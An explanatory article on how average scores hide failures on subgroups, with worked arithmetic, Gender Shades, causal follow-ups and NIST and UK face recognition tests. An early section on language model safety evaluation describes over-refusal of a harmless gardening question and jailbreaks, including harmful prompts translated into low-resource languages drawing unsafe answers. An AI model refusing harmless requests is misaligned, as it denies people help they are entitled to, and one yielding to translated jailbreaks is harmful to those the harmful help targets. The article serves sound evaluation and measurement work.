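# How average scores hide failures on subgroups: from face analysis to language model safety

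## How an average can hide a failure

Developers and outside testers usually judge an AI system by running it on a large set of test cases and counting how often it gets them right. The result is an aggregate metric, a single number that averages over the whole test set. For example, a face recognition system might be 97% accurate, or a chatbot might decline 95% of dangerous requests. Such a number is useful for comparing two products or tracking one over time. But a system with an excellent average can still fail most or all of the time for a small group of people, in one language, or under one combination of circumstances.

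Suppose a pharmacy has an automated phone line that works out which prescription each caller wants. If the line gets 95 calls in 100 right, its aggregate metric is 95%. A slice is any part of the calls that the pharmacy measures separately, such as calls from a noisy street, calls in Welsh or calls longer than five minutes. A slice of people who share a trait, such as callers over seventy, is a subgroup, and one that combines two or more traits, such as women over seventy, is an intersectional subgroup. Reporting the score for each slice separately is called disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires this of clinical trials, by race, gender and age. The worst-slice score is the lowest score of any slice. If the line gets 97% of calls from quiet rooms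 right and 61% of calls from the street, its worst-slice score is 61%.

### Words for language model safety

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should decline some requests. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so a model that declines 45 of 50 requests for help with fraud has a refusal rate of 90%. A high rate is good only if the requests are harmful. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, as when a gardener asks how to kill the weeds on a gravel path and gets a warning about violence. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* against reading safety scores without capability scores, since a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

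A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, so 12 harmful answers to 200 requests give a rate of 6%. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, writes this rate as an average. Each request scores 1 if the answer fulfils the harmful intent and 0 if the model refuses, and the rate is the sum of the scores divided by the number of requests.

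Even a rate this simple depends on how successes are counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method reached 89% on a model and a rival method 31%. For the first figure, a request in effect counted as a success if any of 392 sampled answers was harmful, while for the second, the testers looked at only one answer. A request with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try will draw at least one in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, so the two figures hardly measure the same thing.

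The grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers, and its mistakes can fall unevenly. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers exactly half the time, and the judge marks about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts harmful answers for one system and undercounts them for the other.

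Some answers are neither refusals nor harmful help. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak test in seven African languages, puts off-topic and incoherent answers in a separate category called deflection. A model may give such answers when it only partly understands the language. Deflection matters most in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, such as Zulu or Javanese. These languages can still have many speakers, as Quechua does, with millions. Researchers also use the term "low-resource" in different ways. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers that used it and found that some based it on the amount of data, and others on the number of speakers, the supply of experts or the state of the software.

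A persona is an identity that someone gives the model or that users state or imply about themselves. For example, a travel company may instruct a model to answer as a cheerful guide, or a user may mention working as a nurse.

### The arithmetic

All of these rates obey the same formula. Cut the test set into slices that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Let w_g be the share of the test cases in slice g, so that the shares add up to 1, and let e_g be the failure rate inside that slice. The overall failure rate is then

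E = Σ w_g·e_g

Each slice's failure rate counts in proportion to its share of the test. Suppose 90% of the pharmacy's test calls are in English and 10% are in Welsh. If 2% of the English calls and 30% of the Welsh calls fail, the overall failure rate is E = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048, or 4.8%.

Now suppose that the pharmacy publishes only E. How bad could one slice be? No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total, which means w_g·e_g ≤ E. Dividing by w_g gives

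e_g ≤ E / w_g

If the overall failure rate is 1%, a slice that makes up half the test can fail at most 2% of the time, and a slice that makes up a tenth can fail at most 10% of the time. A slice that makes up 1% of the test can fail every time, since its bound is 1% / 1%, or 100%. This happens when all the failures are in that slice. Barocas and colleagues give an example with 100 data points, where all 90 from group A are correct and all 10 from group B are wrong, so the overall accuracy is 90%.

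A model with an overall error rate of E can fail every example in a slice whose share of the test is no larger than E. Raising the average from 99% to 99.9% reduces the maximum size of such a slice from 1% of the test to 0.1%.

An average can also combine increases and decreases. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with harmful prompts, first unaltered and then with jailbreaks applied, and the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, or 7.57 percentage points. Few of the models were close to that average. The three smallest had a mean increase of about 21 points, while the mean change for the five larger ones was roughly zero, and three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

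### Three ways for a failure to stay hidden

The simplest case is a slice that is in the test but has a small weight. The pharmacy tries its line on 1,000 recorded calls, ten of them from people who stammer. The line fails on all ten and handles the other 990 correctly, so the pharmacy reports a failure rate of 1%. But the shares w_g describe the test calls, and the shares among real calls may differ. If the pharmacy is next to a speech clinic and 15% of its real calls come from people who stammer, 15% of those real calls will fail.

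Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with an image-reading model that has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive kind of cancer.

Safety benchmarks can have subgroups just as small. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests, using eight prompts for each of 335 kinds of risk, so each kind makes up 0.3% of the average. On its scale, where 1 means refusal and 0 means full compliance, complying with all eight prompts for one risk instead of refusing them would lower a model's average by only 0.003. Averages can hide failures in broader categories too. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, averaged 0.89 overall but 0.21 on automated decision-making, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.64 overall but 0.04 in that category. Two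 of the fourteen models had perfect scores because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached them. None of the other twelve scored above 0.21 on automated decision-making, so perhaps its prompts look less harmful than a request for a weapon. Either way, a reader who saw only the 0.89 couldn't tell which category was weak.

A slice can also be missing from the test. Suppose the pharmacy records no test calls in Welsh. Then w_g = 0, so w_g·e_g is zero whatever e_g is, and the bound no longer applies because it would require dividing by zero. E would be the same whether the line handled every Welsh call correctly or none, and recording another 10,000 calls in English would not change that.

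Researchers looked for failures of this kind by translating harmful requests to the model GPT-4 into twelve languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports on a smaller, later test, which put 75 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in six languages. The prompts drew no unsafe answers in English, but drew 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A test using only the English prompts would have missed these failures. The exact percentage is uncertain because software labelled the answers and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones.

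The remaining case is harder to spot, because every group is in the test and none is small. The pharmacy tests 400 calls, 100 from each of four groups, and counts the failures:

| | Younger callers | Older callers | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10% |
| Men | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 10% |
| Both sexes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A report by sex shows a 10% failure rate for both women and men, and a report by age shows 10% for both older and younger people. Both reports are accurate, but even someone who read both would not know that the line fails one in five older women and one in five younger men, but no older men or younger women.

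In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in which a classifier approves Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. The classifier approves exactly half of each group when checked by race alone or by gender alone. They call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" and found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up by Kearns and co-authors found that common techniques for making classifiers fair often satisfy checks on single traits but leave substantial violations in groups defined by a combination of traits.

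Exact cancellation like this is probably unusual. Dilution seems more likely, and the earlier bound applies within a subgroup too, because the failure rate for women is itself a weighted sum of the rates for younger and older women. If the failure rate for women is 5% and older women are a tenth of the women tested, the rate for older women could be as high as 50%. Gender Shades, a test of three face classifiers by skin type and gender, found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall.

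The idea of looking at the intersection of two traits comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) discussed a suit by five Black women against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women, and it would not let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim. Crenshaw compared their position to standing in a traffic intersection, where harm can come from either road or both at once. "Intersection" has a narrower meaning in measurement, where the tester counts failures among people who have both traits instead of inferring their failure rate from the figures for each trait.

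### The average and the worst slice

An average shows how often a system will fail on a mix of cases like the one in the test. A pharmacy needs that number to decide how many staff should stand by for failed calls. The worst-slice score shows how often the system fails the people it serves worst. The two scores can rank products in opposite orders. If phone line A fails on every call from people who stammer, who make 1% of all calls, and on no others, while line B fails on 3% of calls in every slice, then line A has the better average, but its worst-slice failure rate is 100%, compared with 3% for line B.

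The distance between the two can be large without anyone contriving it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models in the ordinary way, to minimise average error, and then measured both accuracies:

| Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds in photographs | 97.3% | 60.0% |
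| Blond or dark hair in celebrity photographs | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the hair task, the worst-group accuracy of 41.1% is worse than tossing a coin. Sagawa and colleagues had picked tasks with a shortcut, such as judging the bird by the background, that works for most of the training pictures but fails for the rest. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, under 1%. The researchers narrowed the gap by training for the worst group instead and stopping early so that the model could not memorise its examples. Worst-group accuracy on the hair task rose to 88.3%, while the average fell by three points.

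The same paper gives a short argument that the worst-slice score limits the overall failure rate, even when nobody knows what mix of users a system will meet. A weighted average can never exceed its largest entry, and it equals that entry when all the weight is on the worst slice. The highest possible failure rate across all mixes of users is therefore the largest e_g. If the pharmacy's worst slice fails 8% of the time, no change in who calls can push the overall rate above 8%, as long as the slices cover all callers and the measured rates remain accurate.

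That last condition is important because someone has to choose the slices. If they are too coarse, even the worst slice's score is an average that can hide a failure. But allowing every possible slice makes the score meaningless because, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the subgroup consisting of everyone it got wrong. Small slices also give unreliable figures. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns AI-simulated survey respondents, recommends printing the worst group's result next to the average, but cautions that a subgroup with thirty human respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

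Even a well-built system can show a gap between subgroups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible predictor will generally perform better for some groups than for others when the groups differ, for instance in how common a disease is. They advise evaluators to state what they assume about the causes of a difference, and to adjust for those causes where possible, before calling the difference unfair.

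## Gender Shades: three face classifiers tested by skin type and gender

Gender classification software labels a photographed face male or female, unlike face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Companies sell gender classifiers to developers, who may use them to tag photographs or target advertisements. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products and broke down the errors by skin type and gender together. The most accurate product labelled 93.7% of the faces correctly, but it was wrong about roughly one in five darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

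### The faces and their labels

Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015, covered 500 public figures, and its makers aimed to collect faces from many parts of the world. Adience, from 2014, covered 2,284 people, 2,194 of whom had a photograph clear enough to label. After sorting both sets by skin type, Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

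| Test set | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

IJB-A's 4.4% amounts to 22 women. A classifier could get every one of them wrong and still score 95.6%.

The new benchmark consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament: 437 from South Africa, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland and 63 from Iceland. These parliaments ranked high for their share of women, and skin colour in the African and Nordic countries tends towards opposite ends of the human range. Official portraits are easy to classify because the sitters are well lit, in a fairly steady pose, with a neutral or smiling expression. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

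Buolamwini and Gebru classified the portraits by skin type rather than race because people in one racial category can look very different from each other and the categories change from country to country. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six types that dermatologists use to classify skin and judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist settled the final skin types. Types I to III count as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The researchers judged each person's gender from the name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph.

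### Results for nine groupings

The three products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tended to do better on their own populations, and Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ to see whether the same held for gender classification. None of the three companies had published accuracy figures on standard tests of the task. These are the error rates from April and May 2017:

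| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

All three classifiers were least accurate on darker-skinned women. IBM's had the widest accuracy gap, 34.4 percentage points between darker women and lighter men. The Face++ results show most clearly why skin type and gender need to be examined together. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker men than on lighter men, but far less accurate on darker women than on lighter women.

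IBM's product also returned a confidence score with each label. The scores were close to 1 for lighter faces but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women. So the scores tended to be lower where the software made more mistakes, but a developer who used only the label would not have known.

### The arithmetic for Microsoft

Microsoft's aggregate error rate is the weighted sum of its four group rates. In the order darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men, the sum in percentage points is

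0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 4.43 + 1.50 + 0.40 + 0 ≈ 6.3

Darker women make up about a fifth of the faces but account for 4.43 of the 6.33 points, or 70% of the errors. Now keep the same four error rates and use the mix of people in IJB-A:

0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0.0 = 0.92 + 0.96 + 0.34 + 0 ≈ 2.2

The aggregate error falls from 6.3% to 2.2%, although the classifier is no better for anyone. The 2.2% is calculated rather than tested, and it assumes that each group's error rate stays the same. IJB-A's photographs vary more in pose and lighting, so they would probably have produced more errors in every group. The calculation still shows how much a benchmark's choice of people can lower a product's overall error rate.

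Reporting error rates by gender or skin type alone would have helped only a little. The 10.7% rate for women is an average of 20.8% for darker women and 1.7% for lighter women. The 12.9% rate for darker faces is an average of the same 20.8% and 6.0% for darker men. The rate for women is therefore about half the rate for darker women, and the rate for darker faces is about three-fifths of it.

A careful reader could have worked out that Microsoft's classifier did poorly on darker women from its error rates by skin type and by gender, along with the size of every group. An error rate of 0.7% on 681 lighter faces is about five mistakes, and 10.7% on 566 women is about 61. Even if all five mistakes on lighter faces were on women, about 56 must have been on darker women. The benchmark had about 271 darker women, so their error rate was at least about 20%. But this calculation only works because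 the classifier made so few mistakes on lighter faces, and a report that covers one trait at a time would not normally include the number of darker women.

Buolamwini and Gebru call their main accuracy figure "positive predictive value", which could confuse anyone checking their results. The term normally means the share of faces labelled female that really are women (or the equivalent for men), but their figures appear to be the share of each group that the classifier got right. If so, the average of the group figures, weighted by group size, must equal the overall figure. It does for Microsoft and for IBM, whose four group error rates average to 12.1%.

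Another calculation supports the same conclusion. If Microsoft's product correctly labelled 89.3% of the 566 women, that is about 505 women. It also labelled 2.6% of the 704 men female, or about 18. Women would then make up 96.5% of the faces labelled female, which is the figure the published table gives as the "true positive rate". The table seems to have swapped the two labels. The error rates still give the share of each group that the classifier got wrong.

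Face++ is the exception. Weighted by group size, its four error rates average 9.2%, but the printed overall rate is 10.0%. The mismatch is mostly among lighter faces, where rates of 6.0% for women and 0.8% for men would average about 3.1%, compared with the printed 4.7%. This is probably a misprint, and it doesn't affect the figure for darker women.

### A check on image quality

Skin type is closely tied to country in the benchmark. Every parliamentarian from Senegal and Rwanda is in the darker group, and every one from Iceland is in the lighter group. The European portraits also tend to be sharper and vary less in pose. The classifiers' errors on the African portraits may therefore come from how the photographs were taken rather than from the faces in them.

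Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking only at South Africa. Its parliament has 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members, and the portraits it publishes are similar in resolution to the European ones.

| South African members | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker men | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
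| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The gap remains, and all of the mistakes by Microsoft's classifier are on darker women. Differences between countries' photographs therefore can't be the main explanation. The zero error rates for lighter women are less certain than they look, because they are based on only 27 women. A classifier that was wrong about one lighter woman in ten would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time. The rates for darker women are based on about 154 people.

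### Two skin groups and two genders

Three of the six Fitzpatrick types apply to people whom others would perceive as white, leaving three for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that this is coarse, and then merge the six types into two. They also point out that a 2012 study by Farinella and Dugelay, which found no effect of ethnicity on gender classification, sorted people only into Caucasian and non-Caucasian. Their own main results are open to the same objection, because the error rate for "darker women" is an average and could hide a higher rate for some of them.

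Gender Shades merged the skin types into two broad groups because anyone judging skin from a photograph can easily be one type off. The people photographed came from countries at opposite ends of the range, so most of those mistakes are harmless. Any random mistakes that remain would tend to mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. Coarse labels therefore probably don't explain a gap this large, though they are a reason to doubt that the study found the worst-off group.

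Later work suggests that skin type alone misses much of the difference in performance between groups. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 photographs from consenting people in 81 countries and areas, who reported their own ancestry and pronouns. Across eight tasks, such as detecting faces and estimating poses, groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry showed much larger gaps than groups defined by only one. The group with the worst results also varied. For example, one face detector did worst on a group of men with African ancestry and another on a group of men with European ancestry.

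The three products could label a face only "male" or "female", and the companies did not explain whether that meant sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru call this view of gender reductionist, but they used the same two labels because they were testing the products as sold. The benchmark therefore cannot measure errors on people who are neither men nor women, whose share in the weighted sum is zero. The study also cannot give an error rate for transgender people, because it did not record which people were transgender.

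### Does skin tone cause the errors?

Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training photographs. They did not claim that skin colour itself causes the errors. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) lists the early work's lack of research into causes and its reliance on closed commercial products as limitations.

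In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM tried to isolate the effect of skin tone by editing photographs. They gathered 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and ran them through IBM's Watson classifier in August 2018. Watson correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. The researchers then lightened or darkened the skin in each portrait, leaving everything else unchanged. Watson gives each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), so they could detect even small changes in its scores.

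Lightening the skin with the simpler of two editing methods changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the darker women. Only 5 of the 212 went from wrong to right, or 9 with the other, more realistic method. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter women produced no new errors with one method and two with the other. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

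"Minimal" may be too strong. Watson misclassified only thirty-odd of the 212 darker women, so lightening their skin corrected about one in seven of those errors with one method and about one in four with the other. Editing also cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record, and Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often suit lighter skin better. Given this experiment, skin tone is unlikely to be the main cause of Watson's errors, but it could still have a smaller effect.

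Hair was the next suspect, because most of the darker women whom Watson misclassified had short hair:

| Watson's accuracy on women | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter | 90% | 99.5% |

By the researchers' count, 72% of the darker women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter women. That difference can explain only part of the gap. If darker women had worn short hair as rarely as lighter women did, these figures imply that Watson's accuracy on them would have risen from about 80% to 84%, which is still well below the 95% for lighter women. (The figures are rough, since the same paper's main results put lighter women at 98.5%.)

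Muthukumar and colleagues then cropped the hair out of the portraits, classified them with other software, and still found a gap. One version correctly classified 66.3% of darker women and 80.6% of lighter women. They concluded that hair did not explain the gap either. But the test shows only that a gap can arise without hair. Watson was given the whole portrait, so hair may still have affected its results.

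The researchers' own explanation is that classifiers rely on facial features. They searched for the smallest part of each picture that was enough for a classifier to label the face "female" or "male". The lips, eyes and cheeks mattered most for women, and the nose and forehead for men. The training photographs showed celebrities, who often wear heavy make-up, and the shape of lips and cheekbones differs on average between women of European and African descent. A classifier trained mostly on European faces with make-up could therefore do badly on African women whatever their skin tone. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not inspect Watson's inner workings and had to use a simpler network of their own, which classified only 70.5% of darker-skinned women correctly.

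Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion about hair in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. The team, from Amazon Web Services, MIT and Caltech, used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. The faces in each set differed in skin tone, hair length and apparent gender but were otherwise as similar as the generator allowed. Paid annotators recorded how each face looked, and the team discarded unrealistic or ambiguous ones. The team then tested two classifiers it had trained. On a copy of the parliament benchmark, both did much worse on darker women, as the commercial products had. On the artificial faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, while gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all mattered.

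Their explanation is that hair length and skin colour are correlated in the parliamentary portraits. If a classifier tends to mistake short-haired women for men, and most of the short-haired women in a test have darker skin, errors caused by hair length will appear to be caused by skin colour.

Both teams found that skin tone had little effect, but they disagree about hair, possibly in part because they defined short hair differently. Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no lighter women with short hair in the benchmark, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues classified 46% of lighter women as having short hair, although both teams used nearly the same portraits. Other research suggests that hair does have some effect. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) identifies hairstyle as one of the main reasons for lower accuracy on women in both gender classification and face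 recognition. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP, a general-purpose model that links images with text, often misgendered people whose hairstyles did not fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair.

Balakrishnan and colleagues report two problems with the artificial faces. When the generator turned a darker man into a darker woman, it tended to add earrings, which could have helped a classifier classify darker women correctly and so hidden a real effect of skin tone. It also tended to add beards to men when it lengthened their hair. They did not test any commercial product.

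The dispute matters most for deciding what to fix. An engineer who blamed skin tone might collect more photographs of darker women. Balakrishnan and colleagues would instead collect photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race, and Muthukumar and colleagues would look for variety in ethnicity, profession and culture. The measured error rates are the same whether the errors come from skin tone, hair length or cheekbones.

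Training data clearly plays some part. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small network on different collections of faces. After training on UTKFace, a public collection, the network correctly classified 55.0% of Black women and 92.5% of Black men. After training on a collection that the researchers had balanced by age, race and gender, the figures were 72.1% and 73.5%. Accuracy rose 17 points for Black women but fell 19 points for Black men and more than 4 points for white women. The test photographs also appear to have differed, so training may not explain the whole change. With UTKFace, the network was more accurate for East Asian women (88.2%) than for East Asian men (70.1%), the reverse of the gap for Black faces. An average over all women would have hidden this difference.

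### The re-test in 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the benchmark again in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and from Kairos, a smaller company, which the original study had not covered.

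| Error rate | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

Every company still had its highest error rate on darker women, but at the three companies from the first test that rate had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. This lowered their overall error rates, and it accounts for about 4.1 of the 5.8 points by which Microsoft's fell. Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter men, and roughly three-quarters of their errors were on darker women.

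The new results also weaken the idea that poor photographs caused the errors. Microsoft's new version classified 98.5% of darker women correctly on the same benchmark, so the portraits must have contained enough information. The results also matter to the dispute over causes, because they show that Muthukumar and colleagues studied IBM's improved version. The Watson classifier they examined in August 2018 had an error rate of 17.5% on darker women, almost the same as the 17.0% in the re-test. That is about half the 2017 error rate, so whatever caused the other half of the errors may already have been gone when they examined it.

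Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether publicly naming companies pushes them to act. Some evidence suggests that it does. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the original study when they announced their updates, and Amazon and Kairos, which the study had not named, had much higher error rates than Microsoft and Face++. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how much they had improved since then, and Kairos did only somewhat worse than IBM.

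IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on a replica of the benchmark, while the re-test found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the re-test counted every label. The earlier version of the software had been least confident about darker women, so a cut-off like this could remove many of the hardest cases from the group that the test was meant to examine.

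The original paper gives enough detail for a company to rebuild the benchmark and tune a product to it. A good score also covers only the conditions in the benchmark, where all the sitters look neutral or smile. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested freely available gender classifiers on computer-generated faces and found a large effect of expression. InsightFace correctly classified 84.8% of "happy" women but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones, and DeepFace 68.7% and 11.3%. Some of those errors may come from the image generator, if its unhappy women did not clearly look like women. On neutral faces from a newer generator, a third classifier, FairFace, correctly classified 99.8% of women and 100% of men.

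## Face search errors by race and sex in government tests

Police and border agencies use face recognition, which, unlike the gender classifiers in Gender Shades, compares photographs with each other. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score for any two faces. It reports a match if the score reaches a cut-off called the match threshold.

One-to-one matching compares two photographs, such as when a phone checks that its user is its owner. One-to-many search compares one photograph with a database, such as when police try to name someone caught on camera. In both, a false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold for a match makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common.

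A false negative on a phone means the owner has to try again, but a false positive in a police search can turn an innocent person into a suspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

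### NIST's 2019 study

The US standards institute NIST ran the largest early test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots, photos from visa and immigration applications, and photos from border crossings.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In one-to-one matching of good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. Some algorithms from China had low rates on East Asian faces, so training data probably contributes to the differences. Women had two to five times as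 many false positives as men.

For one-to-many search, the researchers built a database of 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women, all aged 20 to 40, and searched it for people who were not in it. At the same threshold, many algorithms had a false positive rate about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men. Some algorithms did not, including one from the French company Idemia, which had similar rates for all the groups tested.

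Using the same threshold for everyone is important because a real system usually has only one. Grother and colleagues point out that most academic studies instead compared groups at equal false positive rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Those studies therefore hid the differences in false positive rates, which mattered most.

### Where NIST's results stand in 2026

NIST keeps testing the algorithms that developers submit. Its *FRTE Demographics* has tables from March 2025 for one-to-one matching. For one-to-many search, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last revised in December 2025, describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but generally still uneven across groups. Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019.

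The one-to-many tables cover eight subgroups, made up of women and men born in each of four regions. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women return a false positive. At that setting, one algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, or roughly 40%, and 19 times as high for West African women. Another algorithm's rates for the other groups were at most three times its rate for East European women.

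These ratios also depend on who is in the database, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. NIST illustrates this with an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose that two different women match once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men match once in 10 million, and women never match men. A search for a woman who is not in the database then returns a false positive with a probability of about

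20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

For a man, the probability of a false positive is 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008. A thousand searches for women would produce about 200 false positives, and a thousand for men about 8. Error rates that look negligible in one-to-one matching can therefore become large in a search.

The results can also be divided by age. At the same threshold, one of NIST's example algorithms wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but only about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

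### The UK police database

On 4 December 2025, the British government disclosed that the face search tool used by police, made by Cognitec, was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups. Police can search about 19 million custody photographs with it and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory, a UK measurement institute, gives the full results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It added photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to about 180,000 custody photographs, which were split evenly between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. To measure false positives, it ran 3,914 searches for volunteers after leaving their own photographs out of the database, so any match was wrong.

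These are the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.80:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Everyone | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The 5.5% for Black people describes neither Black women nor Black men. The volunteers included 60 Black women and 51 Black men, so the figure is a weighted average:

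(60 × 9.9% + 51 × 0.4%) / 111 ≈ 5.5%

Black women were 54% of this group. By the bound e_g ≤ E / w_g, their rate could have been at most 5.5% / 0.54, or about 10.2%. The measured rate almost reached that limit, so nearly all the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches for women.

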